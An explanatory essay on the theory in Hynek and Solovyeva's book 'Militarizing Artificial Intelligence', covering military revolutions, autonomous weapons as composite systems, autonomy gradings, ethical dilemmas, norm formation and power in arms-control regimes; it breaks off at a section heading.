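# The theoretical framework of "Militarizing Artificial Intelligence" by Nik Hynek and Anzhelika Solovyeva

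## What is the book about, and how does it understand military AI as a technology?

*Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* (Routledge, copyright 2023) is an academic book by Nik Hynek and Anzhelika Solovyeva, security scholars at Charles University in Prague. It is about the spread of artificial intelligence through armed forces, and above all about the autonomous weapons system (AWS), a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has publicly pressed for a treaty against such weapons since 2013, but there was still no treaty when the e-book came out on 1 July 2022. Hynek and Solovyeva set out to explain how far AI is changing war and why so much alarm about it had not produced a ban.

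Hynek and Solovyeva came to military AI from the study of arms control. Their previous book together, *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament* (2020), is subtitled *A Power-Analytical Approach*, a reference to Hynek's method of explaining the rules on a weapon by the kinds of power at work in them. Solovyeva, who now works under the name Angelika Suchanová, studies the "political construction of warfare technologies", according to her Charles University staff page.

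The book has two parts of three chapters each. The first part is about technology and strategy. It opens with the theory of military revolutions, then models autonomous weapons as "multi-layered composite systems", and ends by comparing the United States, Russia and China. The second part is about politics. It covers the dilemmas that autonomous weapons raise, the campaign against them, and how power operates in their regulation. Hynek and Solovyeva accuse the campaign of "over-securitizing" the issue, or making it look more urgent than expert debate supports.

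All three chapters of the second part closely match journal articles by Hynek and Solovyeva. Chapter 4 corresponds to *Going Beyond the “Killer Robots” Debate* (Solovyeva and Hynek 2018), which sets out the case for and against on six dilemmas. Chapter 6 corresponds to *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems* (2021), and chapter 5 to *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek 2023). They submitted the 2023 article to *AI & Society* in November 2021, and the journal accepted it in December 2022, five months after the book went on sale, so the chapter may lack changes made for the journal's referees. The arguments in the three articles are certainly Hynek and Solovyeva's own, but they are only indirect evidence of what the matching chapters contain.

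None of the articles on Charles University's publication list for Hynek closely matches the first part of the book. The evidence for Hynek and Solovyeva's view of the technology comes from the book's first chapter and Routledge's description of the whole book.

### Revolutions in military affairs

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) occurs when new technology, together with new doctrine (an armed force's shared teaching on how to fight) and organisation, changes how wars are fought. The standard example in the wider literature is the German campaign of 1940. France and Britain also had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the German army had built formations and a way of fighting around using them together.

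The idea goes back to Soviet military thinkers, who in the 1970s and 1980s wrote of "military-technical revolutions", in which the technology came first. The newer term, "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), reflects a growing recognition that doctrine and organisation matter too. Theorists still disagree about how much they matter, and Hynek and Solovyeva classify them by their position on this question in the first chapter. Andrew Krepinevich treated technology as a necessary condition of a revolution. Others held that it "usually", "normally", "often" or only "sometimes" drives change in the art of war, and Williamson Murray and MacGregor Knox thought it rarely plays a decisive role.

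Hynek and Solovyeva draw two bodies of work from this range. Writers in the first take technology seriously and look for technological change, operational innovation (new ways of using equipment in the field) and organisational adaptation occurring together. Dima Adamsky added a fourth element, strategic culture (a country's inherited habits of thinking about war), which he considered the decisive context for any revolution in military affairs (RMA).

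Writers in the second body give technology a marginal place but agree on little else. Clifford Rogers reserved "military revolution" for changes in fighting that also have very wide social, economic and political effects. For Knox and Murray, a military revolution transforms the whole of society and the state, and RMAs are the smaller transformations that accompany or follow it. Michael Horowitz explained innovation by what a state chooses, which depends on geostrategy, international norms, domestic politics and cultural openness, and by what it can manage, which depends on technology, money and organisational capital.

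The theorists do agree that new technology alone does not make a military revolution, and this is the point that matters most for AI. For example, buying target-recognition software does not revolutionize an army that keeps its existing doctrine and command structure.

Theorists agree less on how to tell when a revolution has happened. Most say that it changes the character of war, meaning how people wage it, but not its nature as organised violence for political ends. Beyond that, their tests differ. Eliot Cohen looked for changes in the relation between offence and defence, in military organisation and command, and in the balance of power. Rogers proposed the much simpler test of how easily forces that have taken part in the revolution defeat forces that have not. Martin van Creveld's list runs from the causes and goals of war to the concepts that people use to think about it. Hynek and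 Solovyeva conclude that one can hardly generalise from these tests. They add that the literature is prone to false positives because scholars have rarely studied revolutions that failed or stopped halfway.

*Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* treats AI as an umbrella term for many technologies that imitate human abilities, rather than as one complete thing. These technologies include machine learning, computer vision, the fusion of data from several sensors, speech recognition and automated reasoning. Armed forces apply them to weapons, but also to battlefield networks, intelligence and surveillance, logistics and war games. Hynek and Solovyeva group all of this under the label "AI-RMA" to find out whether the existing theory can accommodate AI at all, and to bring that theory closer to reality.

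Hynek and Solovyeva's complaint about the literature is fair, but it also weakens their own label, "AI-RMA". If theorists cannot agree on the signs of a completed revolution, the label describes only a loose hypothesis. Under Rogers's test, a war in which the side rich in AI gained no clear advantage would at least count against it. With a list of signs as long as van Creveld's, almost any large change in armed forces could pass for part of a revolution. Hynek and Solovyeva do treat the question as open, asking "whether and how" AI fits the concept.

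The comparison of the United States, Russia and China takes up 35 of the first part's 77 pages, and the theory justifies that length. If a revolution depends on doctrine, organisation and perhaps strategic culture, which belong to particular states, nobody can identify it by examining the technology alone. Three countries with access to similar algorithms might have three different revolutions, or one of them might have none. In Routledge's description, the great powers' rising military budgets and research spending form one side of the contest that the second part analyses, with campaigners and scientists on the other. The chapter therefore both tests the theory against actual states and introduces the governments whose interests a ban would have to overcome.

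Routledge's summary gives no findings for individual countries, but other research shows the kind of difference such a comparison can reveal. According to Chatham House (2021), American military culture tends towards optimism about technology and looks to cutting-edge systems to solve tactical and strategic problems. The Russian approach is more utilitarian. Russian strategists see uses for AI in command and control, electronic warfare, information warfare, logistics, training and medicine, but they mostly discuss it as a way to strengthen methods they already have. American planners are therefore more likely than Russian planners to expect AI to bring an RMA rather than an improvement, even where the software is much the same. This is Adamsky's point about strategic culture, and it is close to Solovyeva's own specialism, Russia's cultural approach to military innovation.

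### Autonomous weapons as composite systems

The book's main claim about technology is in its second chapter. Hynek and Solovyeva say that they will examine existing ideas of what a "revolutionary technology" is in this chapter and show the limits of those ideas in the light of AI. Earlier theorists could link a revolution to an object such as the tank or the atomic bomb. This is difficult with AI, which is not such an object and has no effect on a battlefield until someone builds it into something else.

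*Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* treats an autonomous weapon as several layers of technology working together, one of which is AI. Routledge does not name the layers in its description of the book, but says the model points to "a complex, non-linear interplay between evolutionary and revolutionary dynamics". In other words, some parts of an autonomous weapon are old and improve slowly, while others are new and improve fast. The overall effect is not the sum of these improvements, because a modest change in one layer can transform the weapon, while a great advance in another can make no difference if the layer next to it cannot support it.

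An armed drone illustrates the layers, though this division into layers is not Hynek and Solovyeva's own. The survey study *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* presented its participants with a drone that protects soldiers while they clear a road of improvised bombs. The drone carries surveillance equipment and air-to-ground missiles, flies by itself, keeps out of a restricted zone, and has software that recognises faces, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. In one survey option, the drone identifies weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them, while in another it identifies the weapons and asks permission to engage.

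The two options use the same airframe, missiles and recognition software. Only the operator's role separates an airborne lookout from a weapon that attacks with human approval. A third version of the drone, which fires without human approval, would meet the definition of an AWS, though its recognition software may be no better than the lookout's.

The data link shows how one layer depends on another. A drone that needs human permission to fire depends on a working radio connection. If an enemy jams the connection, the drone can hold its fire and be useless when the soldiers need it, or it can be programmed to fire without permission. Jamming is an old technique, but it gives the designer a reason to leave more of the decision to the software. This is one way evolutionary and revolutionary elements could affect each other, and studying the software alone would not reveal it.

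*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* shows that official definitions of autonomous weapons focus on different parts of such a system. NATO's distinction between automated and autonomous systems concerns software. An automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable result, while an autonomous one acts on acquired knowledge and may be unpredictable. The Dutch definition of 2017 concerns the human's place in the attack and does not mention learning. It covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a human has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. A weapon running on simple fixed rules could satisfy this definition. Hynek and Solovyeva have their own grading of autonomy, which belongs with their account of humans and machines.

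The composite view also explains why banning "the AI" differs from banning the weapon. A ban on military AI would cover far too much, including software for scheduling repairs or reading medical scans. It would also miss some weapons that pick their own targets, since a munition can home in on any radar signal matching a stored pattern without using machine learning. A writer for NDU Press (2021), the publishing house of the US National Defense University, mocked the idea that anyone could ban fully autonomous systems, arguing that AI "is a science, much like physics or mathematics" and lacks the bulk of a nuclear weapon, which inspectors can detect and monitor.

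This is a sound argument against banning AI, but not against banning a class of weapons. Chemistry is a science too, and states have banned chemical weapons. Some advocates of a treaty already make this distinction. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, recommends general rules for weapons that "use sensor processing to apply force to targets", so that the treaty would also apply to technologies nobody has yet foreseen. The composite model is therefore no objection to a ban as such, and if anything it supports the way PAX would draft one.

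It can be hard to verify whether a weapon acted autonomously. In 2021 a United Nations report described Kargu-2 drones that had hunted down and "remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya, and many news outlets presented this as the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle. Bode et al. (2023) note how hard it is to establish whether the drones were in a fully autonomous mode. The head of the manufacturer maintained that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button. The dispute was over the operator's part in the attack, and wreckage is poor evidence of that.

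### Are people part of the system?

The drone example included the operator as one of the layers, but it is uncertain whether Hynek and Solovyeva would do the same. The answer affects how the two parts of the book fit together. In a sociotechnical account, people and institutions are components of the system, just as sensors are, while in an engineering account the system consists of hardware and software, and politics acts on it from outside.

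Several things favour the engineering reading. The book places the composite model in its part on technology and strategy, and covers politics in a separate part. Its catalogue keywords include "integrated technological model" and "cyber-physical systems", an engineering term for computing that senses and acts on the physical world. In its abstract, *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems* similarly asks how the technology "becomes embedded with and concurrently impacts two social structures: ethics and law". That wording implies that the technology and the social structures start out separate, although they affect each other.

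Hynek's description of his own work favours the other reading. According to his biography on AbeBooks, the online bookseller, he studies how security, space and power combine to produce "institutionalised composite systems and assemblages", with autonomous weapons as the first example. Here "composite systems" plainly includes institutions. RMA theory also favours this reading, because it treats organisation and doctrine as part of the revolution itself.

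A fully sociotechnical account would go further than either of these hints. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency in targeting as "distributed" because the practices that lead to an attack take place in several locations and across several networked systems, so no single person or machine makes the decision. A model of this kind has to start from the staff, procedures and software together, and it covers the AI tools that help officers choose targets as well as autonomous weapons. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also takes a systems view of AI across defence and considers the debate on autonomous weapons too narrow. Hynek and Solovyeva start with a similarly broad idea of military AI in their first chapter, but by the second part they have narrowed their subject to weapons.

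On balance, *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* seems to place an engineering model of the weapon inside a broader theory of military change, with the politics added afterwards. This is uncertain from the public evidence because it depends on whether the layers in chapter 2 include people. The answer matters for regulation because a law requiring an operator's approval before a drone fires would change the weapon itself if the operator is one of its components. If the operator is outside the system, the law would only restrict how soldiers use an equally capable weapon, and they could lift the restriction during a war.

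## How does the book relate humans, machines and state violence?

It is unclear whether the composite model in *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* includes people. In a separate 2023 article, Solovyeva and Hynek grade weapons on two scales to measure how much of an attack people still carry out.

One scale ranks weapons by how much of the kill chain they complete by themselves. The kill chain is the sequence of detecting, tracking and engaging a target. At the bottom, a weapon only helps a person who decides whether to fire. In the middle, it can complete an attack on an object such as a radar or an incoming missile, which the article calls non-lethal engagement. At the top, it can complete an attack on a person.

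The other scale is the complexity of the weapon's behaviour. A weapon either follows a script, a plan people fixed in advance, or uses AI to adapt to its surroundings and learn. A script need not be software; a landmine's pressure trigger counts as one.

| What the weapon does in the kill chain | Follows a script | Adapts and learns |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a person who decides to fire | Predator drone | Reaper drone with AI object recognition |
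| Completes attacks on objects | Harpy, Patriot | Bylina, a Russian electronic warfare system |
| Can complete attacks on people | Landmine, SGR-A1 | Kargu-2 |

A landmine kills without an operator, and its victim may be a soldier or a child, but it "decides" nothing, because pressure is its only input and people choose where to lay it. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, belongs in the lethal row because it treats any human it detects there as a target. It does not have to tell soldiers from civilians, because nobody may enter the zone. People also watch it through cameras, and its autonomous mode is optional.

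The Harpy is an Israeli drone that can circle for hours before it dives onto an enemy radar. It finds the radar by its signal, but people set the parameters and choose the area. The Patriot, an American missile-defence battery, stays in one place and fires within tight limits at objects in the air. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is in the learning column only provisionally, because what it did in Libya is disputed. Solovyeva and Hynek add that makers of such weapons have reasons to understate what they can do, to avoid censure, and to overstate it, to attract buyers.

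The middle row is the least convincing part of the grading because it sorts weapons by their intended target rather than by whom they kill. During the Iraq war in 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado fighter jet with its crew aboard (Huelss 2019, *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*). Solovyeva and Hynek accept that the Russian S-300, an anti-aircraft system, can be lethal when it fires at crewed aircraft, and by that reasoning the Patriot belongs in the bottom row too.

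### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

In the 2023 article, only the learning weapons in the bottom row are AWS. Solovyeva and Hynek define an AWS as a weapon that can "select" a human target, "decide" to engage it and carry out the attack without a human interface. They put "select" and "decide" in quotation marks partly because engineers train the software to pick its targets.

Solovyeva and Hynek's 2018 article sets stricter conditions on where and how an AWS fights. The weapon must work without human supervision in open and changing surroundings, be usable for attack as well as defence, and run on AI. They call the SGR-A1 a mere precursor because it works in a closed zone. A sentry gun that learned but stayed in the same closed zone could meet the 2023 definition but not the 2018 one. However, the 2023 definition mentions only human targets, while the 2018 article also covers attacks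 on vehicles and buildings.

Both definitions leave out weapons that the usual one covers. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) still gives the usual definition, which does not require the weapon to learn. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains the danger of a high threshold, using a British definition that requires a weapon to understand "higher-level intent". Autonomous weapons that fall short of this end up in a grey area or pass as merely "automatic", and nobody addresses the problems they pose. The 2018 definition has the same weakness, which the 2023 grading partly repairs by giving the excluded weapons a place on the grid.

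The grading may not be in the book, however, because it was probably a late change made in response to the journal's referees, whom Solovyeva and Hynek thank for inspiring it. They also thank one referee for drawing their attention to the Kargu-2 incident.

### The six dilemmas

On each of the 2018 article's six dilemmas, Solovyeva and Hynek collect the arguments against AWS and the replies without taking a side:

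1. Can anyone predict how the weapons will behave?
2. Do they dehumanize the decision to kill?
3. Do they depersonalize the enemy, whether combatant or civilian?
4. What happens when humans and machines fight together?
5. What do the weapons do to national strategy and to stability between states?
6. Can they operate within the law, and who answers for what they do?

The second, third and fourth dilemmas are the closest to the act of killing.

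The case against dehumanized decisions begins with guilt, mercy and an inborn reluctance to kill, emotions that restrain soldiers and protect civilians. A machine has none of these, so its victims cannot hope for a reprieve. Soldiers also use judgement to tell a fighter from a civilian who carries a gun, and to notice when a fighter is wounded or wants to surrender. The law of war is too incomplete and too open to interpretation for anyone to reduce these judgements to fixed rules. Finally, unlike a machine, a soldier can act heroically beyond the call of duty or refuse an illegal order.

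Defenders of AWS reply that this describes an ideal soldier. Real soldiers get tired and feel fear, hatred and the desire for revenge. They make decisions amid noise and contradictory information. Some overreact and kill civilians or their own comrades, while others hesitate and prolong the war. Defenders argue that a machine has no such emotions and, if programmed never to break the laws of war, could not break them. It could also record violations by every side. On honour, they say that roughly 99% of combatants do not seek glory and just want to complete the mission with few casualties.

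The point about human failings is strong, but the one about programming assumes that someone can write the laws of war as instructions, which the critics deny. Until someone does, the defenders can only claim that machines would do better than real soldiers at particular tasks, and they would have to show it for each task.

The third dilemma is about how the attacker sees the enemy. Critics say killing has always been personal, because a human was present and made the decision. Drones already put physical distance between the two sides, and AWS would add psychological distance, making it easier to order a killing. General choices made by designers long before would replace a soldier's decision about a particular person. The enemy would become an object to be processed, and war would become a "factory of death".

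The reply is that much of war is already impersonal. Artillery crews fire at people they cannot see, and a buried bomb kills whoever passes. Being shot by a human machine-gunner or burning in an explosion is no more dignified than being shot by a robot, and the victim has no reason to care which kills them. If AWS aim more accurately, they may even make war more personal in one sense, by hitting the intended people and sparing others.

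This reply is effective against the claim that AWS make death worse for the victim, but less effective against the worry about the attacker. A dying soldier may not care who decided to fire, but other people can still object that nobody considered whether he had to die.

The fourth dilemma arises because AWS will at first fight beside soldiers rather than replace them. Critics expect this to put soldiers in danger. A government may start a war believing that machines can win it, then have to send people when the machines fail or the enemy adapts. Soldiers may trust the machines too much (automation bias). Commanders may risk soldiers' lives to recover a robot that can cost millions of dollars and holds valuable intelligence, and soldiers who see it as a comrade may risk their own. The robot may fire on its own side or fail to carry out a legitimate order that conflicts with its programming.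 Its cameras may also damage trust within a squad, because everyone knows it is recording them.

Defenders answer that protecting soldiers is the main reason to build unmanned weapons. Machines can take over dull, dirty and dangerous tasks, relieve overloaded operators, and reduce psychological trauma and suicide among troops. They might also reduce friendly fire, because exhausted or disturbed soldiers shoot their comrades.

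Nobody can settle this dilemma in general, because both sides are predicting how particular units will work with particular machines. The same cameras count as an advantage in the second dilemma, where they expose war crimes, and as a drawback in the fourth, where they undermine the squad. The more recent *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) treats the problem as one of command and examines how a machine can act on its own initiative within limits that follow from the commander's intent. It recommends realistic joint training so that commanders learn what a machine cannot do, but it leaves open how to deal with the tendency to treat capable machines as human.

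### Scripts, learning and the minds of developers

One reply in the first dilemma is that no AWS is ever free of humans, and Solovyeva and Hynek adopt this view in 2023. They follow the legal scholar Tim McFarland in saying that the behaviour of machines originates "in the minds of their developers" and that the line between automated and autonomous systems is artificial.

Yet their grading seems to need the line between scripted and learned behaviour. The SGR-A1 can kill a person without an operator, and it doesn't count as an AWS only because its behaviour is scripted. If scripted and learned behaviour both come from the developer's mind, it is hard to see why the difference should matter so much. Solovyeva and Hynek answer in a footnote that their divisions are only heuristic and that a weapon can move along the scale as its software improves. This is a reasonable defence of a diagram,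 but it works less well here because they use the same division to define which weapons count as AWS.

One of the book's examples suggests a better answer. Engineers taught a program to find tanks by giving it 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, then tested it on new photographs. They chose the pictures but did not write the rule for recognising a tank. The program's behaviour therefore originated with people, but they could not work it out in advance by reading a set of written instructions. Where the behaviour originated helps to decide who is responsible for it, while how predictable it is affects how well anyone can control the weapon. The two claims are therefore compatible, but only if developers can be responsible for behaviour they could not foresee.

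AI agents make that harder to accept. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents that combine a large language model with tools and memory so that they can plan and act. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent would break this goal into smaller ones and reorder them as the situation changed. It would also decide which sensors to use, how to weigh conflicting reports and when to consult a human. Davidovic concludes that neither the developer's intent nor the commander's could sufficiently explain the outcome.

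Davidovic argues that the way software merges sensor data for a pilot or commander often determines why a weapon hits one target rather than another. On the kill-chain scale, such software counts only as support for a human decision. An agent could therefore rank at the bottom of the scale even though the person who approves the strike has little left to decide.

Solovyeva and Hynek called general AI "a distant prospect" in 2023 and found it hard to imagine a weapon that could reason about its goals. That judgement now looks mistaken. A single language-model agent can now work with radar data, radio transcripts and plain-language orders, and it can plan towards a goal without being self-aware. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Davidovic reports that the United States used language models in the 2026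 war on Iran. She also notes that it is unclear how far agents have taken over merging battlefield data.

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) use force without human approval in the final stage. These reports fit the 2023 article's view that real autonomy is confined to narrow tactical situations, but not its expectation that an operator would always be able to approve or stop the attack.

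### Norms that grow out of practice

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss offer a rival account in which a weapon's degree of autonomy matters less than how operators routinely use it. They define norms as standards of appropriate behaviour. Some norms come from public debate and end up in law. Others, which they call procedural norms, develop inside organisations out of what seems to work. An army adopts a system because it is fast or protects its soldiers, and its operators settle into a routine. The routine then defines how much human control is enough, and other armies feel pressure to follow. By the time diplomats discuss a treaty, a standard already exists. Bode and Huelss call this "silent norm-making".

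Hynek and Solovyeva list the SGR-A1, Patriot, Harpy and Kargu-2 together as systems with automated or autonomous features for selecting and attacking targets. Whether a system follows a script or learns is secondary for them, since a simple system can also change what soldiers regard as normal.

Their clearest evidence comes from cases like the Tornado incident. According to the official inquiry, which Huelss quotes, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The military cleared the crew of wrongdoing because they had followed procedure, and it kept using the Patriot. Huelss takes this to show that a norm of acceptable human control had emerged, although it could not rule out deaths like these.

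The case shows that one military tolerated weak control after a fatal error, but it is harder to establish whether this became an international norm. Bode's later project looked for similar patterns in the United States, China, Russia and Japan. According to Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, secrecy forced the researchers to rely on manufacturers' brochures, informal conversations with officials and accident reports. These sources are better evidence of what armies do than of what they consider right.

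Bode and Huelss's account is based on the idea of distributed agency. In *Norms are what machines make of them*, Huelss describes agency as an effect of how people and machines work together, rather than something either has alone. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* places these ways of working together on a spectrum, by how much human or machine agency they allow.

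This explains why a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, may control very little. Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, calls control "nominal" when people appear to exercise it but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. She told Ruigrok that in air defence they sometimes have only ten seconds. Bode recommends that operators check the system's output against other sources and have channels for reporting problems to its designers. In her essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), she adds that armies should first say what the human is there for. Someone meant to be accountable, for example, needs the authority and time to make a real decision.

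### The state's part in violence

The six dilemmas better explain why a government would want AWS. In the fifth, Solovyeva and Hynek report the fear that leaders will go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers die, but they also list this effect as an advantage because it removes "democratic resistance" to sending forces. Critics also regret that a machine cannot refuse an illegal order, while defenders expect the same obedience to give leaders control over how their forces behave in a crisis. AWS would thus weaken two checks on state violence, the public's fear of casualties and the soldier's conscience. Procedural norms explain little of this because they concern how armies use force more than why governments choose war.

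Bode and Huelss can explain how a state comes to accept less human control without deciding to. Training, equipment and habit left the Patriot crew with a minute to decide, and none of this required a parliamentary vote. An analysis that starts from arguments for and against a future weapon will tend to miss such a change, because it may already have happened in an older weapon.

They also show more clearly that the state does not act alone. In the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues, Marijn Hoijtink describes how armies and technology companies test new systems in the war in Ukraine, which makes it harder to separate developing a weapon from using it. Raluca Csernatoni argues that the largest companies have gained geopolitical power of their own by controlling data and computing. The 2018 article treats companies mainly as possible users of AWS or as parties that could be blamed.

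If agency is distributed across the whole arrangement, though, a government can more easily say that nobody in particular was at fault. The 2018 article includes the simple reply that some human always launches the weapon and is responsible for it. But *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* warns that the person in the loop may take the blame for a decision over which they had little influence. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike could be blamed in this way, even though others chose the system and set the time limit.

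## How does power shape the rules on autonomous weapons?

States negotiate the rules on autonomous weapons, and companies, campaigners and international officials try to influence them. Hynek and Solovyeva analyse this contest in the sixth chapter of *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* and in a matching article, *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems*. They use a classification of power from Barnett and Duvall's *Power in International Politics* (2005).

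### Four kinds of power

Scholars of international relations usually think of power as one state's ability to make another do something against its will. Barnett and Duvall found this too narrow. They define power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape how far actors can control their own fate. This broad definition still excludes free persuasion, such as when one government convinces another by argument alone, though Barnett and Duvall think this rarely happens.

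"Militarizing Artificial Intelligence" classifies power by two distinctions. The first is between interaction and constitution. In interaction, actors who already exist do things to each other, as when a gunman gives orders to a passer-by. In constitution, the relation makes the actors what they are, in the way that nobody can be a master without a slave. The second distinction is between direct and diffuse relations. The gunman controls the passer-by on the spot, while a voting rule can constrain people long after its authors have died. Together the distinctions give four kinds of power.

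| | Direct | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between existing actors | Compulsory power | Institutional power |
| Constitution of the actors themselves | Structural power | Productive power |

Compulsory power is direct control over another actor. It can be unintentional, as when a bombing raid kills civilians by accident. It does not require weapons either, since campaigners can shame a government into changing its policy. One of Barnett and Duvall's examples of shaming is that activists successfully pressed the Clinton administration to sign the landmine treaty, but the United States never signed it.

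Institutional power is indirect control through rules and procedures that no single actor owns. Such rules favour some members over others and can keep an issue off the agenda. If one state owned the institution, Barnett and Duvall would treat it as that state's tool and call the power compulsory.

Structural power creates positions that exist only in relation to each other, such as master and slave or capital and labour. These positions give people unequal abilities and shape what they believe their interests to be, so those at the bottom may accept their place.

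Productive power works through knowledge and language. No particular actor controls it, and it shapes the advantaged as well as the disadvantaged. Categories such as "rogue state" or "weapons of mass destruction" affect which policies seem reasonable. In war, classifying people as "civilians" or "combatants" protects some and exposes others to attack.

The four kinds of power can support one another. For example, the language of human rights created the role of human rights monitor, which is productive power, and monitors can then exercise compulsory power by shaming governments.

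### From kinds of power to a theory of regimes

Hynek used this classification to rebuild the theory of international regimes. In the standard definition, by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, a regime is the principles, norms, rules and procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in some area of international relations. In *Regime Theory as IR Theory* (2017), Hynek divided the scholarship into three waves. Writers in the first wave explained regimes by the benefits of cooperation, such as lower costs and less uncertainty. Those in the second gave more weight to knowledge, including scientists' influence on governments. Those in the third drew on philosophers such as Michel Foucault and treated theory as a means of exposing power.

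Hynek sympathized with critics who thought the first wave of regime theory was too complacent. Susan Strange objected that its definitions left out hidden agendas and the complaints of the weak. Another critic, Keeley, applied Krasner's ideas to the Mongol and Athenian empires, which shows that a regime can include unwilling members.

In *Theorizing international security regimes*, Hynek (2018) argues that scholars' habit of explaining regimes through one school of thought at a time "hindered, rather than helped" the understanding of regimes in which several forces work at once. *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament* (2020) adds that regime theory grew up mainly around economic and environmental agreements and so had limited use in security. Hynek wanted to combine insights from several schools coherently, so he organized them around the four kinds of power.

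He defines a security regime as an intertwined set of "normative discourses", political structures and agencies through which power operates in an area of security "with a regulatory effect". A regime thus consists of ways of talking about right and wrong, relations of rank or equality among the participants, and the participants themselves. The participants' expectations do not have to converge, so this definition suits autonomous weapons better than Krasner's, because governments disagree about almost everything to do with these weapons.

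It is less clear whether autonomous weapons have a regime. Hynek's 2017 article also discusses "non-regimes", areas in which states have no agreement to coordinate their policies. Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty restricting weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering. According to Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, their expert group has produced 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to the weapons and that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. This is a limited regime at best, and *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems* accordingly refers to an "emerging regulatory framework".

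In 2018 Hynek and a colleague compared eight established regimes, covering small arms, landmines, cluster munitions, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, drugs, and cyber weapons. They organised the comparison around four themes:

- **The "perennial relevance" of productive power.** Language and knowledge matter in every regime.
- **Contingent systems of differentiation.** Regimes sort actors into unequal classes that could have been different. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for instance, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a bomb before 1967.
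- **Real or imagined military centrality.** It matters how important a weapon is to armed forces, or how important they believe it to be.
- **The manipulation of categories.** Actors can move the boundaries of what a rule covers, for example by setting as high a threshold as the British definition of an autonomous weapon does.

### Why "everything starts" with productive power

The 2021 article applies the approach to autonomous weapons. *In Corporate We Trust* (Vincent, 2023), a master's thesis at Central European University, describes how Hynek and Solovyeva examine states, intergovernmental organisations, civil-society groups and technology companies through their positions on a ban. They pay most attention to productive power, where "everything starts", because each of these actors tries to frame the ethical question in its own way.

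Before states can ban a class of weapons, they have to agree that the class exists and decide what belongs to it. If the definition requires a weapon to learn, the ban would not cover the SGR-A1 sentry gun, which does not learn. The campaign's phrase "killer robots" also draws attention to the machine rather than to the officers who deploy it.

The other kinds of power affect what happens next. Barnett and Duvall's general remarks suggest which kind each actor might hold, although this allocation is not taken from the 2021 article. States hold institutional power through the voting rules. Campaigners lack military force, but they can try to shame governments. International organisations give states a place to bargain and can also exert pressure themselves. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the authority of his office to urge states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

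Hynek and Solovyeva also report resistance to a ban and "blocking coalitions", so their starting point does not commit them to the view that better language will secure a ban. Successful framing may get a weapon onto the agenda, but a state with a veto can still block the result.

### China's position of 2018

In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. All four kinds of power help describe this position, though the reading that follows is an illustration and not Hynek and Solovyeva's own.

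China's wording separates two things that many campaigners want to ban together. It lets a state build the weapon and still count as a supporter of a ban, which is an example of productive power. Creutz writes that China's rhetoric and votes allow it to portray itself as a responsible great power while it invests heavily in autonomous warfare. In 2024, China presented a robot dog armed with a machine gun. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, similarly find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of how people and machines should work together.

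A ban on using autonomous weapons but not on possessing them would also involve structural power, because it would create two unequal positions. Some states would hold the weapons in reserve, and the rest would have to trust their promise not to use them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a precedent. It banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and several great powers went on to build large stockpiles.

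China's institutional power comes from the CCW's rule that all parties must agree. China has since said that it would accept a binding treaty "when conditions are mature", which requires the parties to first agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. Russia and the United States would have to agree too, so China gives up little by supporting a treaty in the meantime.

Finally, continued development preserves China's compulsory power, because China can use or threaten to use the weapons it builds. China's position also weakens the campaigners' compulsory power, since a government that says it supports a ban is harder to shame for opposing one.

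Of the four types of power, productive power fits this case least well. Barnett and Duvall describe it as a diffuse process that nobody controls, whereas Chinese diplomats chose their words deliberately. Barnett and Duvall do count struggles to fix a meaning as possible expressions of productive power, but a phrase has to spread before it can shape what others take for granted. China's wording gave it diplomatic cover but does not seem to have spread. By 2026 the leading proposal was a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. This approach separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, whereas China's wording separates use from development.

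### Did Hynek and Solovyeva underrate technology companies?

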